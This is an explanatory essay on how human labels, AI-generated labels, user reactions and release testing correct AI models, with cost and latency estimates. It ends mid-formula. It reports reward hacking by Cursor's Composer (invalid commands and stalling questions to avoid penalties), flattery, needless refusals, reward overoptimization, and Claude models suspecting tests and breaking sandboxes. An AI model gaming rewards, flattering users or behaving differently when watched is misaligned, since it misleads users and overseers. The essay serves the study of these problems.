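# How fast and at what cost human judgment corrects an AI model: labels during training versus evaluation before release

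## Two points at which people can correct a model

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude starts out as a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Its developer turns it into an assistant through further training, called post-training, and people can correct its behavior at two points. During post-training, they can judge single responses or pairs of responses. Each judgment is called a per-example label, and the developer trains the model on many thousands of them. Once a version is complete, people can carry out a release-time evaluation, in which they test the version and decide whether to release it, hold it back or change it.

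Suppose the assistant flatters its users, as an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o did in April 2025. A user describes a plan to put his savings into a shop on a street with no foot traffic, and the assistant calls the plan brilliant. A labeler compares two responses, one full of praise and one that mentions the lack of foot traffic, and picks the second. Her label marks which response is better, so she doesn't need to know why the model flatters or how often. But a single label changes the model very little, and users see no change until the developer has trained the model on the whole large dataset of labels and released it.

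A release tester checks a finished model for the same fault. He assembles a few hundred plans, sound and unsound, counts how often the assistant praises the unsound ones, and compares that rate with the rate for the version already in use. If the rate is too high, the developer can withhold the new version that same day, but it will still flatter until somebody works out where the flattery came from and trains it away.

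Labelers can also introduce the fault themselves. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on post-training, lists flattery, or sycophancy, among the biases that labels pass on to models. The bias reflects a human weakness, and developers often don't think to mention it in the labeling instructions.

### The post-training pipeline

Thinking Machines' *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a page of software documentation, describes the three stages of the classic form of post-training. The first is supervised training, in which people write good responses to a set of prompts and the developer trains the model to imitate them. The result is called the initial policy, where "policy" is the usual name for the language model under training.

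The developer next collects preference data to train a reward model. The policy produces two responses to the same prompt, and a labeler marks the better one. Lambert points out that the chosen response need not be correct, only better than the other one. The developer trains the reward model on these choices until it can score a new response roughly as the labelers would have. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the policy toward responses that score well. Nobody reads the individual responses at this stage, so the labelers' judgment reaches the policy only through the reward model.

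Throughout this process, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints or snapshots. Any of them can go to testers, and one eventually becomes the release. Developers often repeat the middle stages several times before the release.

The early datasets were small. According to Manning's textbook chapter *Alignment through principles*, InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, used about 13,000 prompts for the supervised stage, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Manning still treats human labelers as the bottleneck, because a new product, a new policy or a fault found in service can require another round of labels. Lambert reports that preference data works best when it is on-policy, meaning that the labeled responses come from the current model or a close relative, so labels stockpiled in advance lose value as the model changes.

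### Feedback latency and correction cost

Feedback latency is the time from a human judgment to the changed behavior of the model in use. For labels it has three parts:

*latency (labels) = collection + training + deployment*

Collecting labels takes longer than the labeling itself. The developer has to find a vendor, sign a contract and agree on detailed instructions. Lambert describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries, in which the first batches are mostly for calibration and the team hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. For subjects in high demand, such as mathematics and coding, the developer must book labelers weeks ahead. To train on the labels, the developer then fits the reward model and runs reinforcement learning against it.

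Evaluation has a longer list:

*latency (evaluation) = wait for a checkpoint + testing + diagnosis + repair + retesting*

Strictly speaking, the wait comes before the tester's verdict. It belongs in the sum because a tester who knows exactly what to look for can do nothing until there is a model to test. The last three terms can also recur, since a repair may fail. If each attempt passes the retest with probability *p*, independently of the others, the developer should expect 1/*p* attempts, and the expected latency becomes

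*wait + testing + (diagnosis + repair + retesting) / p*

Suppose the wait takes four weeks and every other step takes one. The total is then eight weeks if the repair always works, or eleven on average if it works half the time.

The two sums overlap in practice because a developer that tests every version before release also tests the version it trained on new labels. The deployment term for labels therefore includes an evaluation. Labeling gives people an earlier chance to catch the fault, but it doesn't replace the evaluation before release.

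Correction cost is the labor, computation and delay needed to remove a fault once somebody has found it. For labeling, labor is the largest visible cost. Lambert puts a smaller data contract at around $500,000. In 2024 his newsletter, Interconnects, estimated that Meta had probably spent $10–20 million or more on preference data for the final version of its Llama 3.1 model, though the estimate rests partly on rumor. These prices are for whole datasets covering everything the assistant does, so they are a poor guide to the price of removing flattery alone. Correcting flattery may take only an extra paragraph in the instructions and a share of the coming batches if data collection is already under way, but it may take a new contract if the last one has ended.

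During evaluation, the developer pays for testers, for the computation that produces thousands of test responses, and for engineers who trace the fault to its source. The developer must then pay for the repair and a second round of tests, which must cover more than flattery in case the repair has damaged something else. Delay also matters more at this stage than during labeling, because a fault that holds up a release holds up every unrelated improvement in the same checkpoint.

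### What Constitutional AI handed over to the model

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, December 2022) describes how a team at Anthropic, the company behind Claude, removed people from part of the labeling. The team trained an assistant to be harmless without any human labels on harmfulness. Instead, they wrote short principles, called the "constitution", and had a language model apply them.

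The method keeps the same pipeline but gives a model some of the work that people did. In the supervised stage, a model that already follows instructions answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful response. The same model then receives a randomly drawn principle, critiques its answer and revises it. It does this four times for each prompt, and the revised answers become the supervised examples. For the preference data, a feedback model receives a multiple-choice question containing a prompt, two responses and a principle, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful response. The probabilities it assigns to the two options become the label. The reward model and reinforcement learning follow as before. Bai and colleagues kept human labels for helpfulness, so their reward model learned from both human and model labels.

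| Work in the 2022 study | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts meant to provoke harm, for the supervised stage | wrote 42,496 | generated 140,335 |
| Principles | wrote 16 for each stage | none |
| Revised answers | wrote a few worked examples | wrote all revisions |
| Harmlessness labels | none | 182,831 |
| Helpfulness labels | 135,296 | none |
| Comparing 24 snapshots | 10,274 comparisons on helpfulness, 8,135 on harmlessness | none |

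People therefore no longer judged the harmlessness of the assistant's outputs to produce training data, only to test the models. The crowdworkers who compared the snapshots were the first people in the process asked to judge which of two trained models behaved less harmfully.

Bai and colleagues give four reasons for the change. They wanted to study how AI systems could help people supervise other AI systems, with less but better human oversight. They wanted to eliminate their previous assistant's evasive refusals. They hoped to make the aims of training easier to inspect, because a page of principles is short enough for a reader to take in, unlike tens of thousands of labels. And they wanted to iterate faster, since changing the objective would no longer require new human labels. They also warn that automating supervision further may obscure how decisions are made.

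The study illustrates how iteration time affects latency. For the previous assistant, crowdworkers had chosen the more harmless of two responses. A canned refusal is harmless, so the labels probably favored refusals, and the model learned to give them. By late 2022 the team wanted an assistant that engages with a sensitive question and explains its objections. It told the workers comparing snapshots to prefer such answers, which changed the tests immediately. But the team still used the old, unchanged labels to train the human-feedback model that served as the baseline, and Bai and colleagues suspect that those labels continued to reward evasion.

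Principles were easier to revise. When the team trained the new models for too long, some became harsh with users or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The team rewrote principles to discourage overreaction, and the behavior seemed to improve, though the team judged this by reading outputs and did not measure it.

The episode also complicates the study's main result, that crowdworkers preferred models trained on AI labels to those trained on human harmlessness labels. The crowdworkers judged by an instruction introduced after the human labels were collected, so part of the gap may come from outdated labels rather than inaccurate ones. The study is better evidence that principles are quick to change than that a model judges harm more accurately than people do.

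AI labels shorten only the collection part of the delay. Writing a principle and running the feedback model replaces the vendor, the contract and the weekly batches, but the developer must still train a reward model and a policy. Lambert writes in *Lecture 7*, a set of course slides, that model-generated data has lowered the price of a post-training experiment and made collection far faster. Manning, which publishes a book edition of his textbook, adds a rule of thumb in its summary of the chapter on such data, which is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Noise tends to average out over a large dataset, whereas a bias in the feedback model recurs in label after label. If that model rates flattery too highly, no human labeler is there to correct it, and a person may first see the result in a finished checkpoint.

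### Where people enter in 2026

Anthropic still trains with a constitution. The version it published on January 21, 2026 explains the reasons behind the behavior Anthropic wants, while the earlier one listed separate principles. According to Fortune (2026), the model critiques and revises its own responses during training, as before, and the company does not rely on human feedback alone. In its announcement, Anthropic says that it sought comments on the document from outside experts and earlier Claude models, and that Claude uses the text to produce several kinds of training data. These include rankings of possible responses, which can serve as per-example labels.

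Anthropic still uses human labels alongside AI labels. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the test report released with the model in July, mentions crowd workers who carry out "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Anthropic's September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 repeats the sentence. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the November card, Zvi Mowshowitz found no meaningful change in the card's account of training. Anthropic has not made public how much the human preferences count, and Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

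Evaluation before release is better documented. According to the September card, Anthropic generally evaluates several snapshots during training for catastrophic risks, and bases its final judgment on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. It runs most evaluations itself, but also considers outside testers' findings when deciding whether to launch. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two of those testers, Frontier Design and METR. Much of this testing is automatic too. The company's main alignment test puts the model through thousands of simulated scenarios. Testing also has a problem that labeling does not, because a model may suspect that it is being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the two November models expressed this suspicion more often than any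 other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behavior in real use harder to predict.

Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that tests found responses to users who talk about suicide and self-harm had become worse in some respects. Anthropic dealt with most of the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives on claude.ai before each conversation, and left the fix in training to future releases. Editing a prompt is quick and cheap, but the model itself still has the fault, so the edit on claude.ai doesn't help a business that reaches the model by another route and supplies its own instructions.

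A developer that wants to stop its model from flattering users can now add a sentence to a constitution in an afternoon and have a model use it to produce labels. The developer finds out whether the sentence worked by testing the trained model, after it has paid for the training. The initial saving is clear, but it is an open question how much of it remains when faults are found later, and how moving human judgment from labels to release tests affects the speed and cost of correction.

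## How a label changes the model, step by step

When a developer uses human labelers to train its assistant not to flatter users, a batch of their judgments has to go through several steps before any user notices a difference. Each step takes time, and the developer can lose some of what the labelers meant at any of them.

### From guidelines to judgments

The developer starts by writing guidelines, because labelers fill any gap in them with their own habits. In an OpenAI experiment described in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), labelers ranked responses to users who talked about self-harm, and some favored responses with the number of a US suicide hotline, which is no help to a user in another country. Mu and colleagues write that fixing such a mistake often means relabeling the data or collecting more.

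In an early OpenAI experiment, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019) trained GPT-2, a small forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, to continue book passages in a happy tone and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. They hired labelers through the data company Scale AI, and sent it written instructions and about 100 comparisons that they had labeled themselves. Scale first taught the task to a few trusted labelers and kept the comparisons on which several of them agreed. It then hid these among its freelancers' work as test questions, and dropped the freelancers who did badly.

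For each passage, the policy produced four continuations and a labeler picked the best. Offering four instead of two spreads the time spent reading the passage over more responses. As a check, 5% of the requests went to five labelers each. Two of the researchers picked the same continuation about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks. Agreement among the hired labelers, or between them and the researchers, was only 38–46%.

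In OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), labelers worked while the policy was training, and a label typically came back about 30 minutes after the policy had produced the text. This speed made quality control harder. By the time Scale identified a poor labeler, some of that person's choices had already shaped the reward model, and the researchers often noticed a drop in quality only after training had ended. They also missed that some labelers apparently picked whichever summary copied its source, which is quick to check. The guidelines for summaries penalized inaccuracy but not copying. The trained model copied whole sentences 71% of the time from Reddit posts and 98% of the time from news articles.

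Ziegler and colleagues concluded that labels should arrive in larger, slower batches, and the vendor contracts that Lambert describes work that way. A developer can't easily postpone a batch, because vendors assign their labelers weeks or months ahead. Lambert expects developers to throw out a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones because of poor quality. A team new to the process may spend the last weeks of its contract collecting labels on responses from a model it has little confidence in.

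### What one label does to the reward model

Once a batch has passed its checks, the developer fits the reward model to it. The usual method assumes that the probability of a labeler choosing one response over another depends on the difference between their scores:

*probability = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))*

Here *r* is the score from the reward model, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, used it to train eight openly available reward models. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing the loss

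*loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))*

For the user who wants to open a shop on a street with no foot traffic, the reward model might give the frank and the flattering response equal scores. The difference is then 0, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. A label in favor of the frank response pushes its score up and the other one down. The strength of the push is the steepness of the loss, 1 − σ(difference), which is 0.5 here. The push would be 0.12 if the frank response were already 2 points ahead and 0.88 if it were 2 points behind. Because the push never exceeds 1, even a label that flatly contradicts the reward model's scores has a limited effect.

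Other labels dilute that effect further. For the happy continuations, Ziegler and colleagues got good results with 5,000 labels. They trained the reward model on eight labels at a time in a single pass through the data, so each label was one of eight that contributed to one of 625 small adjustments. Results were similar with 10,000 or 20,000 labels and worse with fewer than 5,000. For summaries, they used up to 60,000 labels.

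A single label also doesn't show why the labeler chose one response over the other. If the frank response about the shop is also shorter than the flattering one, the reward model could just as well learn to favor short responses. Frankness becomes the best explanation of the labels only when labelers choose frank responses across many prompts, whether those responses are long or short.

The labels must also agree. Suppose a share *q* of labelers prefers the frank response, and let *d* be its lead in score. The average loss is then

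*−q log σ(d) − (1 − q) log σ(−d)*

This is smallest when σ(*d*) = *q*, which gives *d* = log(*q*/(1 − *q*)). If the labelers split evenly, their labels cancel and the lead is zero. A 60% majority produces a lead of 0.41, and a 90% majority produces a lead of 2.2. Collecting more labels from the same divided group makes the estimate of the lead more precise but not larger.

### From scores to behavior

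Fitting the reward model changes nothing for users until the developer trains the policy against it. In the reinforcement learning stage, Ziegler and colleagues gave each response the reward

*R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))*

where π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the current policy gives response *y* to prompt *x*, and ρ(*y*|*x*) is the probability under the initial policy. The second term penalizes the policy for drifting away from ordinary text, and β sets the size of the penalty. Each run used two million responses, or 400 for every human label in the case of the happy continuations.

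The best policy under this reward makes each response likely in proportion to ρ(*y*|*x*) · e^(*r*/β). A lead of *d* in score therefore multiplies the odds of one response over another by e^(*d*/β). With β at 0.1, the lead of 0.41 from a 60% majority would multiply the odds by about 58. This figure is only an illustration, because developers may rescale the scores, as Ziegler and colleagues did, and real training stops short of the best policy. But it shows how a modest majority among labelers can produce an almost fixed habit in the model. A slight taste for flattery can therefore have a large effect if most labelers share it, even though a single label has little influence.

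Deployment comes last, and the release schedule may hold it up longer than any technical step. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, writes that most developers give users a new model only as a named release every few months. The published durations are uneven:

| Step | Duration | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Write guidelines and engage labelers | booked weeks ahead for mathematics and coding | Lambert |
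| Sample responses and get a judgment back | about 30 minutes in a live system | OpenAI |
| Collect and check a dataset | weekly batches over about six weeks | Lambert |
| Fit the reward model | no hours given; one pass through the labels | Ziegler and colleagues |
| Train the policy | one run of a small model finished while the researchers slept | Ziegler and colleagues |
| Deploy | with a named release, every few months | Jain |

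The training times come from a model with 774 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and today's leading models take far more computation to train. Even so, most of the documented delay comes from arranging the human work and waiting for a release.

### Skipping the reward model

Developers can shorten the computing steps. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) describes a method that trains the policy on preference data without a separate reward model. It relies on the formula for the best policy given above. Solved for the score, that formula gives *r* = β log(π/ρ) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The extra term cancels when a labeler compares two responses to the same prompt, so the developer can put the policy's own probabilities into the preference loss:

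*loss = −log σ(β log(π(chosen)/ρ(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected)/ρ(rejected)))*

The developer now uses a label for the frank response to train the policy directly, which makes that response more likely relative to the flattering one than it was in the initial policy. The developer skips a training stage, and the policy doesn't have to generate responses during training. In the paper's own experiments, the method matched or improved on reinforcement learning in summarization and single-turn dialogue.

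The loss has the same form as before, so one label still has a limited effect and the developer still needs many that agree. With direct preference optimization, the policy learns only from the responses in the dataset, whereas a reward model can score new responses that the policy produces as it changes. In 2024 Interconnects described direct preference optimization as easier to scale but reinforcement learning as having the higher performance ceiling. Collecting the labels takes the same number of weeks with either method.

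### Reactions from users

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has cut the whole path to hours by using the reactions of people who are already working with its models. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. In a simplified version of the reward that Jain describes, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing a suggestion earns on average

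*0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25*

so the model does best by showing only suggestions with a better than one in four chance of acceptance. The keypress supplies the reward directly, and Cursor has no labels to commission. In September 2025, releasing a checkpoint to users and gathering their reactions for the following update took between one and a half and two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

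*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a cycle of about five hours for updating Composer, Cursor's model for programming tasks. In that time, Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from user interactions, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model, tests it for regressions and deploys it. In a live comparison of versions, the improved version's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

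These reactions are a by-product of use and differ from commissioned labels in what they can correct. Cursor can't give its users guidelines or ask them to compare two responses for flattery, so it has to infer their judgments from behavior, which is often ambiguous. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, an outside attempt to re-create the system, counts a suggestion as rejected if the user hasn't pressed Tab within ten seconds, even if the user has only looked away. Jackson and colleagues call their training signal noisy and need large batches to see progress. The method could even increase flattery, because users may react well to being told their plans are brilliant.

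The rapid cycle also created new faults. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid tool command. The model then began issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided a negative reward. Cursor responded by counting those commands as failures. Composer later avoided risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because the reward didn't penalize it for code it hadn't written. Cursor's staff noticed the drop in edits through monitoring and changed the reward.

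### New labels from a changed instruction

AI labeling still follows a written instruction, unlike user reactions. After changing a principle, the developer can rerun the feedback model on the stored pairs of responses.

Bai and colleagues don't report how long their 182,831 AI comparisons took. If each took two seconds and 100 copies of the model ran at once, relabeling the whole set would take about an hour. A hundred people working at one minute per comparison would each need about 30 hours, and the developer would first have to find them and teach them the new instruction. Both speeds are assumptions, but a developer can add computers more easily than trained labelers.

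The method of Mu and colleagues does without stored safety labels. They split a policy on refusals into simple propositions, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response is judgmental". During reinforcement learning, a grader model estimates the probability that each proposition is true of a new response. A weighted sum of these estimates is then added to the score from an ordinary reward model trained on helpfulness:

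*total reward = reward model score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …*

where each φ is an estimate from the grader and each *w* its weight. To change the policy on apologies, a researcher edits a rule, checks the grader's prompts, refits the weights on machine-written examples and trains again. The researchers labeled only 518 responses by hand, to tune the grader's prompts. On a measure that combines safety with usefulness, with a maximum of 100, their model scored 97.1, against 91.7 for one trained on human safety labels.

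The result depends on a capable grader. The largest one judged 93.6% of the propositions correctly and the smallest only 43.8%. The 93.6% may be too high, since the researchers had tuned the prompts on the same 518 responses.

With AI labels, people also stop reading most of the outputs. A human labeler who compares hundreds of responses may notice and report a new kind of flattery that the guidelines don't mention, but the grader checks only the propositions that somebody thought to write down. Liu and colleagues first used human labels as examples to guide AI labelers. In their second stage, which covered tens of millions of pairs, people didn't label any. Pairs also skipped the AI labelers if the reward model confidently agreed with the existing label, so an error that the reward model shared could pass without further checks. Bai and colleagues warn that reducing the need for human feedback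 makes it easier to deploy models that people haven't thoroughly tested and observed.

### A run that rewarded the worst outputs

People who do read the outputs may still have no way to act on what they see. While Ziegler and colleagues were training GPT-2 to write happy continuations, a change to their code introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. That would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty for drifting away from ordinary text, and the two errors together kept the penalty working. In effect, the policy trained on

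*−r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))*

and so moved toward fluent text with the lowest possible score from the reward model.

The guidelines told labelers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even when its tone was cheerful. Because the sign of the reward was reversed, such text earned the highest reward. The policy soon produced nothing else, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after it finished.

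The paper doesn't describe what the labelers did that night. But it says that any labeler could have prevented the outcome if given the power to stop the run, which implies that labelers were seeing the outputs as they came in. Under their instructions, they could only mark the explicit text down, and the run rewarded the policy for producing it. More careful labeling would not have helped. In the live system, the software retrained the reward model 19 times during a run as new labels arrived. Accurate labels would have made the reward model better at recognizing explicit text, and with the sign reversed, the policy would have been rewarded more reliably for writing it.

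The labeling format also gave labelers no way to report that the outputs were getting steadily worse. In an early version of the task, they rated each text from 1 to 10, so they could give every explicit passage the lowest mark. In the later version, they had to pick the best of four texts, even if all four were explicit. In both versions, they could judge only the texts they were shown, not the training run that produced them.

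Ziegler and colleagues suggested a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets assembly-line workers stop production when they see a defect. A labeler with that power could have stopped the training run as soon as the outputs turned explicit.

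## Repeated rounds of preference collection

A labeler who can stop a run protects against training that goes wrong. But labels lose value even when training goes as planned, so developers ask their labelers for new ones.

### The collection cycle

One cycle of sampling responses, labeling them and training on the labels is a collection round. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, and Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, both write out the repeated cycle as an algorithm. In slightly simplified form, the developer begins with the initial policy π₀ and repeats these steps for each round *k* from 1 to *n*:

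1. Sample two responses to each prompt from the latest policy, πₖ₋₁.
2. Ask labelers to pick the better response in each pair. Their choices form a new dataset, Dₖ.
3. Combine Dₖ with some, all or none of the earlier datasets.
4. Train a reward model rₖ on the combined data.
5. Train a new policy πₖ against rₖ, starting from π₀ or from a later policy.

After the last round, the developer keeps whichever policy does best on a separate set of test prompts.

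Repetition changes the sum for feedback latency. If only the last policy goes to users, a label from the first round has to wait for all the others:

*latency (first-round label) = n × (collection + training) + deployment*

If a developer runs four two-week rounds before release, labels from the first round take eight weeks to affect users and labels from the last round take two, plus deployment time in both cases. Each additional round provides fresher labels but delays the improvements from earlier rounds, unless the developer also releases intermediate versions.

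### Why labels age

The first reward model is trained only on responses from the initial policy, and during reinforcement learning the policy soon produces text unlike anything in the labeled data. In an Anthropic experiment that Dong and colleagues cite, the trained policy's responses were on average more than e²⁵ (about 70 billion) times as probable under that policy as under the initial one. A 250-token response reaches that ratio if the probability of each token rises by about 10%. Even then, responses typical of the trained policy would have been extremely rare among those the labelers saw.

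Suppose the initial policy answers the would-be shopkeeper either bluntly or politely, and labelers prefer the polite responses. The reward model learns to score warmth highly. Training then makes the policy warmer until it calls the plan brilliant, which no response in the labeled data did. Because the reward model was not trained on such praise, it may score it even higher. If it does, the score keeps rising while real quality falls, which is called overoptimization. In a new round, labelers see this praise for the first time and can mark it down.

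The old labels are still correct but less useful. A labeler who preferred a polite response to a blunt one in January would probably do so again in June, but her January choice is little help in scoring what the model writes in June. Labels can also become outdated because the developer changes its mind about what it wants, as Anthropic did about evasive refusals in 2022. In that case, adding new labels to the same dataset leaves the contradictory old ones in place.

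Developers of large models adopted repeated rounds early. In April 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* described how an Anthropic team updated its reward models and policies roughly every week with new human labels. According to Wolf and colleagues, the team wanted to fix reward models that judged high-scoring responses inaccurately because they had too few examples of them. Meta collected labels for Llama 2 in weekly batches and trained Llama 3 in successive rounds. Both companies also took care that the two responses in a pair differed enough for a labeler's choice to be informative. Dong and colleagues report that Anthropic sampled from copies of the policy saved at different points in training, while Meta varied the randomness of the sampling.

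Lambert nevertheless calls the need for on-policy data "not well documented" and infers it mostly from reports in which several stages of training helped. Dong and colleagues made a more direct comparison by training an eight-billion-parameter model with direct preference optimization, once on a fixed dataset and once in three rounds of 20,000 prompts, with new responses sampled each round. On AlpacaEval 2, an automated test of conversation, the model trained in rounds had a win rate of 31.3%, against 22.5% for the model trained on the fixed dataset.

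In this experiment, a reward model that the team had trained beforehand ranked the new responses in every round, so the improvement came without any new human judgment. This result suggests that an existing reward model can be more useful when the developer applies it to current responses. The size of the gain is less certain, because automated tests of this kind are easy to overfit. Dong and colleagues could raise the score to 44.8%, but the model's results on academic tests then dropped significantly.

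### Fifteen versions of a chat model

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta ran the cycle on a commercial product. Users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger can create AI characters and chat with them, and Meta trained 15 versions of the model behind the characters. Work began in January 2024. The paper gives both April and September 2025 as the end date, but its results stop in April, so the 15 versions took about 16 months. Meta tested the first seven before the public launch in July 2024 and deployed the other eight afterwards.

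The goal was engagement, which Meta measured by breadth (how regularly users engaged with the characters during a test period) and depth (how much users engaged if they did so at all). The team also tracked safety and how well characters kept to their descriptions. Higher engagement means that people used the product more, but not necessarily that the answers were better, since flattery could also increase engagement.

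After each deployment, the team drew a sample from millions of conversations, filtered it for privacy and safety, and removed near-duplicates. It capped each character's share of the sample at 3%. Trained labelers ranked pairs of responses by how engaging they were, flagged needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrote poor responses. The team then trained new reward models and a new policy. Before launch, labelers compared each version with the one before it. After launch, Meta typically gave the new version to 10% of users and compared them for a week with another 10% who kept the old one. Because of this live test, each round took at least seven days.

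Seven of the eight versions deployed after launch increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Meta also added features, so new labels were not the only cause. For example, letting characters generate images on request raised breadth by 1.7%.

The paper also shows how quickly a reward model becomes outdated. The table gives the share of pairs in which each reward model's ranking matched the labelers'. Random guessing would score 0.5.

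| Reward model trained on labels up to | September 23 batch | October 18 batch | November 18 batch | December 29 batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 23, 2024 | 0.725 | 0.572 | 0.558 | 0.575 |
| October 18 | 0.715 | 0.721 | 0.557 | 0.555 |
| November 18 | 0.732 | 0.743 | 0.725 | 0.619 |
| December 29 | 0.742 | 0.735 | 0.754 | 0.742 |

The September model scored 0.725 on its own batch and 0.572 on the next one, which Meta collected 25 days later. On labels from live chats, in which labelers talked to the characters themselves, its score fell from 0.608 to 0.503, about the level of chance.

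In the table, the September model did no worse on the December batch than on the October one, so almost all of the drop came with the first new batch instead of building up over time. The December model judged the September batch as well as the September model had, even though it was also trained on three later batches. Old and new labels were therefore compatible, but labels from one period did little to help the reward model judge batches from the other. Nie and colleagues credit the compatibility to labeling guidelines that they kept almost unchanged, so a developer that rewrites its guidelines to stop flattery can't count on the same result.

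The drop reflects more than how far the policy had moved. Each batch also brought different prompts, topics and perhaps labelers, and a reward model has an advantage on any batch it has trained on. Whatever the causes, a reward model that looks accurate on existing labels may do little better than chance on the responses it scores next.

Noise in the labels can hide whether a round has helped. In a separate experiment, three labelers judged each pair. When Nie and colleagues tested reward models against one randomly chosen label per pair, accuracy was 59.0% before training and 58.9–60.2% after. On pairs for which all three labelers agreed, accuracy rose from 66.8% to about 71%. Models trained on single labels did as well on these pairs as models trained only on unanimous labels. A developer can therefore save money by buying one label per training pair, as long as it buys several per test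 pair. Nie and colleagues caution that this may hold only for subjective qualities such as engagement.

Prompts become outdated, as labels do. Meta trained two policies from the same checkpoint and varied only the prompts. One policy's prompts came from conversations with the latest model, and the other's came from conversations with earlier versions. In a live test, the policy with recent prompts had 10.6% more engagement depth and 1.6% more breadth. Each prompt contained the conversation so far, including the model's replies, so the policy trained on old conversations was learning to continue a style that the current model no longer used.

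### Version 12

In one round, the reward model's scores indicated a large improvement, but users' behavior suggested that the model had become worse. Before release, Meta measured how often its reward model scored the new version's response above the old version's. For successful versions, this win rate was usually between 50% and 65%. Version 12 reached 70.7% on prompts from user traffic, but in the live test, engagement depth fell by 2.9% and breadth barely changed.

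Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to overoptimization, meaning that training had pushed the policy toward responses that the reward model scored unreliably. The win rate on conversations from internal testers also suggested this. It was only 43.7%, so the reward model preferred the old version there. Both figures came from offline tests, so Meta could have had them before any user talked to version 12, but their meaning became clear only after the live result.

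Meta now treats a large gap between the two win rates as a warning, keeps the win rate below 65% and aims for about 60%. Versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit, and engagement rose again. The rule is plausible, but the evidence for it is one clear failure and a few successes with one product, so another developer would have to find its own limit.

Emoji use had also jumped in versions 11 and 12, and Meta reduced it by changing the labeling guidelines and the mix of training data. Labels alone may not be enough to fix such a problem, however. In a further experiment, the team removed all emojis from responses before the reward model scored them, so using emojis could not increase the reward. The average number per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Policies tend to copy the style of the conversation in the prompt, and those conversations contained emojis, so Meta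 began to clean the prompts as well.

Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, while saying thanks or good night, so a model trained to predict a thumbs-up learned to favor that kind of text. Nie and colleagues compare this to the flattery problem in ChatGPT. After version 12, they no longer considered these predictions safe as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, and used them only to help choose examples for supervised training.

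Repeated rounds repaired several faults. The characters often answered Hindi speakers in English, partly because the reward model scored English replies higher. Meta added examples of the failure and extra preference pairs, and the failure rate on difficult test prompts fell from 75% to 1.5%. Needless refusals peaked at over 30% of internal test prompts in versions 5 and 6 and had fallen to about 20% by version 15. The paper describes the process as self-correcting because faults disappeared within a few versions, or a few months at Meta's average pace. The correction also depended on staff who measured the fault and chose new data to counter it, and none of the paper's main metrics measures flattery.

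### What each round inherits

Meta recovered from version 12 within a round, but a new round doesn't always undo overoptimization. Wolf and colleagues studied this in a simulation with a 410-million-parameter policy and a main reward model of 70 million parameters. A reward model with seven billion parameters took the place of the labelers. Its scores counted as the truth, so the researchers could see exactly when the small reward model's scores diverged from real quality. Each run had four rounds, with labels for 1,000 instructions in each, and the simulation was small enough for the researchers to repeat most settings eight times.

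They measured each policy's distance from the initial one as the average of log(π/π₀) over its responses, the quantity that Ziegler and colleagues penalized in their reward. In the first round, true quality collapsed beyond a distance of about 200. By the fourth round, quality held up at the same distance. By then, the small reward model had become more accurate on the responses that policies produced. But gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth under every setting.

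The best way to handle old labels was to keep them all. Training each reward model only on the newest 1,000 instructions still worked better than a single round, which shows that fresh labels help even when their number stays the same. Adding the earlier labels helped further, probably because the reward model then had more data. This raises the computing bill. If a developer runs *n* equal rounds and retrains on all its labels each time, it processes

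*(1 + 2 + … + n) / n = (n + 1) / 2*

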